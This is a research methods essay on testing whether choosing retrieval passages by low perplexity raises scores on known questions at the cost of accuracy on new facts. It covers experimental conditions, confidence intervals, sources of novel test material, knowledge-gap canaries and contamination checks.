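Suppose a familiarity rule selects the needed fact 20% of the time (s = 20%) and a usefulness rule selects it 90% of the time. If the model uses 95% of the facts it receives, it scores 19% with the familiarity rule and about 86% with the usefulness rule. Nearly all the errors under the familiarity rule then come from selection, and changing the rule would fix most of them. The results for single, plausible documents suggest that many current systems are in this position.

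If the model uses only half of the new facts it receives, the scores are 10% and 45%, and even perfect selection could not raise accuracy above 50%. A model is more likely to fail to use a new fact when the claim seems implausible, when the model has already committed to an answer, or when an outdated passage in the same prompt supports its memory. The developer would then have to change how the model treats the evidence as well as how the evidence is selected. The simplest way is to instruct the model to answer only from the document, but this would make it more likely to repeat both the document's errors and its new facts.

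## How to test for the trade-off

To test whether selecting context by familiarity raises scores on known questions and lowers them on new ones, researchers would have to compare it with other selection rules on both kinds of question while keeping everything else the same. The parts of such an experiment already exist, mostly in studies of other problems.

### Setting up the comparison

The target model has to stay the same throughout, because its knowledge and perplexity scores both depend on its training. Its settings should stay the same too. Researchers sometimes lower the sampling temperature to make answers more repeatable, but Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it changes the behaviour being studied. Lowering the temperature can also make the results less certain. For example, if a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly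 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of questions, a temperature of zero, at which the model always gives its likelier answer, triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove.

Every selection rule should choose from the same candidate passages, for example ten per question. Some should contain the answer and others should cover the same subject without it, because if all ten contained the answer, even a bad rule would do no harm. For questions about recent changes, the ten should include an outdated page.

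The rules should also fill the same number of tokens. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant news articles to prompts that already contained the evidence, and the first 20 caused most of the drop in performance. A rule might therefore win only because it supplied less text. The passages should also be similar in length, because a new name raises the perplexity of a short passage more than that of a long one.

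The experiment needs five conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| No context | The question alone | How much the model can answer from memory |
| Random choice | Passages drawn at random from the ten | The benefit of having any passages |
| Relevance rule | The passages that best match the question | The result of a standard method |
| Familiarity rule | The passages with the lowest perplexity | The result of the rule under test |
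| Known-correct passages | The passages that contain the needed facts | Roughly the best that selection could achieve |

For each question, the researcher should also record whether the chosen passages contained the answer, to separate errors of selection from errors of use.

### Pairing known and new questions

Each known question should have a new counterpart that is as similar as possible. The simplest way is to ask the same question about the same text twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Tighidet and colleagues built the MemoReason benchmark this way. They object that an earlier benchmark, CofCA, used different questions for its real and fictitious documents. The gap in scores between the two sets could have been due entirely to a difference in difficulty.

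A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly without context. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) ran this test on 100 questions about common misconceptions and similar subjects. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49, so researchers have to sort the questions separately for each target model.

A model can answer a question correctly once by guessing. If it has a 30% chance of being right, it will answer correctly three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. In Yigit-Sert's experiment, GPT-4o got 38% of its known questions wrong after it received passages meant to support the correct answer, and Llama got 42% wrong. The passages may have misled the models, but some of their original correct answers may also have been lucky guesses. Sorting the questions by the results of several attempts, then measuring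 no-context accuracy with fresh attempts, would help distinguish these two explanations.

Old questions that the model cannot answer belong in a separate group, because the facts needed to answer them were probably in its training data. Counting these questions as new could hide worse performance on facts the model has never seen.

### The main estimate

The main estimate compares the familiarity rule's gain over a control on the two sets of questions:

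gain = accuracy with the familiarity rule − accuracy with the control

difference = gain on known questions − gain on new questions

In the invented example from the previous section, the familiarity rule scored 90% on known questions and 10% on new ones, while the usefulness rule scored 80% and 70%. With the usefulness rule as the control, the familiarity rule's gains are +10 points on known questions and −60 points on new ones, so the difference between them is 10 − (−60) = 70 points.

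The difference can mislead unless the accuracy on new material is reported beside it. If the familiarity rule had scored 75% on new questions, it would have gained 10 points on the benchmark and 5 on the new questions. The difference would still be positive, at 5 points, even though the rule improved accuracy on both sets. A rule that lost 30 points on both sets would have a difference of zero and look harmless.

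The same problem arises when researchers compare models. In MemoReason, Llama 3.1 8B lost less accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when invented names replaced real ones, but Claude was far more accurate on the invented version. Tighidet and colleagues therefore rank models by their accuracy on fictitious documents and list the drop in accuracy separately. They also report the growth in each model's error rate. Claude's rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, a factor of 1.78, the largest increase among the nine models.

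Selecting context by familiarity could work better on new questions than selecting it at random, but worse than selecting it by relevance, so researchers should report comparisons with both controls.

### How certain the estimate is

For each pair of questions, the researcher can calculate

d = (familiarity − control on the known question) − (familiarity − control on the new question)

where each score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of d over all n pairs is the main estimate, and

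standard error = √(variance of d / n)

95% confidence interval = estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

With 300 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error is 4.0 points and the interval extends 7.9 points either way. This is precise enough to detect a 70-point difference but not a 4-point one, about the size of FaviComp's lead over plain summaries. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 4,700 pairs.

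Scoring both rules on the same questions makes the estimated difference between them more precise without adding questions. In one of Miller's examples, two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance by a third. Averaging over several answers to each question also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this averaging reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

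The formula above assumes that the pairs are independent, but questions about the same document usually are not. If a rule discards the key passage of a document, it may fail on all the questions about it. The standard error then has to allow for clustering:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over documents ( Σ over the document's pairs (d − average d) )² )

Suppose the 300 pairs came from 60 documents, and all five pairs from each document gave the same result. The experiment would have only 60 independent observations, and the interval would extend 17.7 points either way instead of 7.9. Miller found a larger effect in real data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

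Tighidet and colleagues allow for clustering by repeatedly resampling whole documents and recalculating the result each time. The library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered intervals. Many evaluations omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which typical standard errors were 40 to 60% too small.

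The same paper describes two safeguards that would suit this experiment. One is to run a test with no true effect, such as comparing random choice with a second random choice. The difference should be near zero, and a large one would suggest a fault in the procedure. The other is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. If the limit is 3 points, only an interval that lies between −3 and +3 would support the conclusion that there is no meaningful trade-off. An interval from −8 to +8 includes zero but would not rule out a trade-off.

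### Where to find new material

Recent news is the most realistic source, because it comes with real outdated pages that contradict the new facts. But a developer's stated training cutoff may not match what a model knows. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without supporting text. Its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, which suggests that its effective cutoff was about nine months before its stated cutoff of December 2023.

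*Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) estimates a model's effective cutoff separately for each source. For Wikipedia, it measures perplexity on the first 512 tokens of documents from each month, drops the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averages the rest. The month with the lowest average is taken as the cutoff, but it does not always stand out clearly, so researchers should leave a margin of some months after it before treating an event as new to the model.

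Questions about recent news can be harder than older questions, but they don't stay new. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 dataset whose questions were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama 3.3 70B now scores above 26 F1 on it without any documents.

Replacing names keeps the difficulty closer to the original, but invented names can raise perplexity by themselves. MemoReason has names such as "Velanthor" and "Tarvien Molquesp". Gu and colleagues changed Geoffrey Hinton to Caleb Ardent and Toronto to Metrovale, names that should be easier to predict because their parts are more common. If researchers replaced names only in the passage with the answer, a familiarity rule might reject it just because the names were odd, so they should replace the names in all ten candidates.

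A passage can also identify its subject without a name. Tighidet and colleagues give the example of "the greatest sprinter", which they would make less specific. They estimate that each document took about two hours of work, and people had to correct almost half of the AI-drafted questions and answers. Invented names also have a limit, because the model has no existing answer about Caleb Ardent. We can use them to test whether a rule keeps facts that are new to the model, but not whether it keeps facts that contradict the model's existing answers.

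Fully fictional documents have no real subject to hide. For NeoQA, GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten news events each, along with 1,800 articles. The program prompted GPT-4o for several incompatible next events and picked one at random, to prevent the stories from copying real events under new names. Glockner and colleagues then discarded 42.5% of the questions because GPT-4o could not answer them from the facts those questions were supposed to depend on.

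Even so, GPT-4 Turbo could answer many of the remaining questions without the articles. Given four options, it chose correctly on 53.6% of questions that combined two facts, but on only 24.4% of questions about lengths of time, which is about the level of guessing. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions. They suggest that GPT-4 Turbo may have benefited because a related model, with similar text probabilities, wrote the answers.

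This is a problem for testing familiarity rules because machine-written news can be new in content but predictable in wording. A rule might therefore select it readily and appear safer than it would be on real news. Asking a model to invent new questions is not enough either. When Liu and colleagues tried this as a comparison for SeedRG, their name-replacement program, models could still answer 18–53% of the questions without context.

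Private collections, such as a company's internal reports, are new to a model and written by people. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) used an internal chat log and a meeting transcript as text their models could not have seen in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. But other researchers usually cannot repeat a test on private documents, and the text is often specialised. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024) argues that specialised text is more complex, so a model should find it harder to predict and to reason about. A low score might reflect this difficulty instead of novelty. Internal documents also repeat public facts, so the no-context test is still necessary.

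Each source has different flaws. If accuracy fell with a familiarity rule on both recent news and text with replaced names, neither the difficulty of news nor the oddness of invented names would easily explain both results.

### Separating wording from facts

A familiarity rule might reject new passages because of the facts they contain or because of how they are written. Researchers can test the effect of wording by having a model rewrite each passage in more and less predictable wording, then asking people to check that the meaning has not changed. Wang and colleagues produced rewrites at different sampling temperatures to study search models, and these would suit this test. If the rule chooses different passages after the rewriting, it is responding to the wording.

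The opposite test changes the facts but keeps the perplexity the same. In the bulletin about the Tidal Survey Agency, a researcher could replace "Maren Okulis" with a common name, such as "Anna Miller", for someone just as new in the role. The researcher then adjusts the wording until the bulletin has the same perplexity as a passage about the previous head, so the rule ranks the two passages equally. If accuracy is still lower on the new question, the cause must be how the target model uses the new fact.

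An exact match is difficult because the model assigns a higher probability to the old name than to the new one. The other words in the new passage have to be more predictable to compensate, so the passages again differ in wording. Running both tests would show how much this matters.

Names and numbers may also need separate tests. Tighidet and colleagues replaced names separately from numbers and dates in 400 questions whose correct answers stayed the same. Olmo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points of accuracy with new names and 0.6 with new numbers and dates, while Qwen3.5 35B lost 1.7 points with new names and 4.5 with new numbers and dates. Only the larger loss for each model was statistically significant.

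### Knowledge-gap canaries

A correct answer can come from the passages or from the model's memory, and accuracy does not distinguish between them. A knowledge-gap canary is a question whose answer is absent from the collection. A system that relies on its documents should decline to answer it, so a correct answer is a sign that the model used its memory.

For *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial systems on 1,000 factual questions. They collected one web document per question and gave every system the same 1,000 documents. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and they used these questions as canaries. They asked each system every question three times.

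| System | Accuracy on all questions | Canaries answered | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy, partly because it almost never declined. When the systems did answer, they were about equally accurate, at 97.0% to 98.0%. Do Rosario and colleagues also used a score that penalises wrong answers:

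score = share correct − 4 × share wrong

Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%. When every canary answer was counted as wrong, OpenAI's system scored highest at 0.862, ahead of Gemini at 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai at 0.767.

The contrast between Gemini and the other two systems is very large, but the study has several weaknesses. CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, who ran the study. The OpenAI and Gemini systems were instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but the CustomGPT.ai system was not. The 18 canaries arose by accident from how the documents were collected. The paper gives a confidence interval of 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai's canary rate, which assumes that the 54 trials are independent. Counting questions instead of trials gives 3 of 18, with an interval of about 6% to 39%.

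A model can also answer a canary by inferring from other passages. The events in NeoQA were fictional, so the models could not answer from memory. When Glockner and colleagues removed a fact that linked the question to its answer, the models often answered as if nothing were missing. Such answers made up 70% to 91% of their errors on these questions.

To test familiarity rules, researchers could create canaries by taking, say, 200 known questions and their 200 new counterparts and removing every document that contains an answer to any of them. Memory can help only with the known questions, so the rate of correct answers on the new canaries estimates how often the model guesses correctly. If a familiarity rule raised the rate on known canaries more than the relevance rule did, part of its benchmark gain would probably come from memory. For methods such as FaviComp, researchers could also check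 whether the summary contains the answer, since the retrieved passages could not have supplied it.

### Checking for contamination

Even if a developer has not published a model's training data, a benchmark can be checked for signs that the model saw it in training. In *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, Li (2023) compared a benchmark's text with two baselines. One was text the model had probably seen, such as Wikipedia articles from its training period, and the other was similar text published after its release. For each text, Li calculated the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. If the benchmark's average is closer to the first baseline, the model has probably memorised some of it. Three reading-comprehension datasets and a collection of news summaries largely showed this pattern for GPT-3 and three LLaMA models, though less so for the smallest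 model. A sample of MMLU quizzes showed no clear sign of contamination.

For the reading-comprehension datasets, Li measured perplexity only on the passages, which came from Wikipedia. The models' low perplexity may therefore come from training on the Wikipedia articles rather than on the questions and answers.

Zawalski and colleagues' method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), measures how predictability changes when the model first reads another sample from the same dataset. With an unseen dataset, the extra sample usually helps because it shows the model the style and subject. With a dataset from training, the model already knows these patterns, and the extra sample tends to disrupt its recall. For each sample x,

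Δ(x) = average log probability of x after another sample − average log probability of x alone

contamination score = share of samples for which Δ(x) is negative

If 170 of 200 samples become harder to predict, the score is 85%. About 100 samples are enough for a stable estimate.

In tests on 13 models with known training data, this method scored a dataset from training higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons, against 75.7% for a method based on the model's average prediction error. Scores above 80% strongly suggest contamination, those below 60% generally do not, and those in between are unclear. On this measure, one Qwen 2.5 model scored 100% on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 27% on its test questions. Its developers had deliberately trained it on the training questions and removed those that overlapped heavily with the test questions.

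Training on closely related text can also produce a high score, so a high score does not prove that the model saw the dataset itself. A very varied dataset can score up to 60% even if the model has never seen it, because one sample helps little in predicting another. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

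A low CoDeC score does not mean the facts are new to the model, which is the more important limit for a test of familiarity rules. A model that has never seen a benchmark may have learned all the answers from Wikipedia. Researchers can use CoDeC as a warning that a supposedly new dataset is contaminated, but only the no-context test shows whether the model can answer the questions without context.

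### The danger of using perplexity twice

Researchers should not use perplexity both to select the context and to identify new test material. Suppose they label a question as new if its supporting passage has a perplexity above 30. A familiarity rule tends to reject those passages, so it would do badly on the "new" questions even if many of them concerned old facts in unusual wording. The labelling would also exclude new facts in ordinary wording, on which the rule might do well. The researchers would then find a trade-off largely because of how they had chosen the questions.

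Low perplexity doesn't prove that material is old either. Zawalski and colleagues point out that methods based on prediction error cannot distinguish contaminated text from text that is easy to predict. CoDeC reduces this problem by measuring a change in predictability instead of its level, but it still relies on the target model's token probabilities. Estimating a cutoff date from thousands of Wikipedia pages is less risky, if researchers then choose questions by date and not by the perplexity of individual passages.

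Researchers can more safely establish novelty from publication dates or from how the documents were made, and confirm it with the no-context test. They can then report the perplexity of both sets as a descriptive statistic. If the new passages are no less predictable than the known ones, that would cast doubt on the idea that a familiarity rule rejects new facts.

### The missing experiment

A literature search found no study that runs this whole comparison on a familiarity rule. The closest is SynthWorlds. When Gu and colleagues let the models search for documents, the change in the gap between real and invented questions had the same form as the main estimate:

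(real − invented, with retrieval) − (real − invented, without retrieval) = retrieval's gain on real questions − its gain on invented ones

This comparison uses retrieval in place of the familiarity rule, with no context as the control. The small positive differences with a single search therefore show only that this form of retrieval helped slightly more with real names.

The SynthWorlds documents and questions are public, so researchers could add the missing conditions by ranking the same search results by perplexity, by relevance and at random. Five conditions with 500 pairs of questions and three answers to each question would require 15,000 answers. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Do Rosario and colleagues collected and graded roughly that many for under $900.
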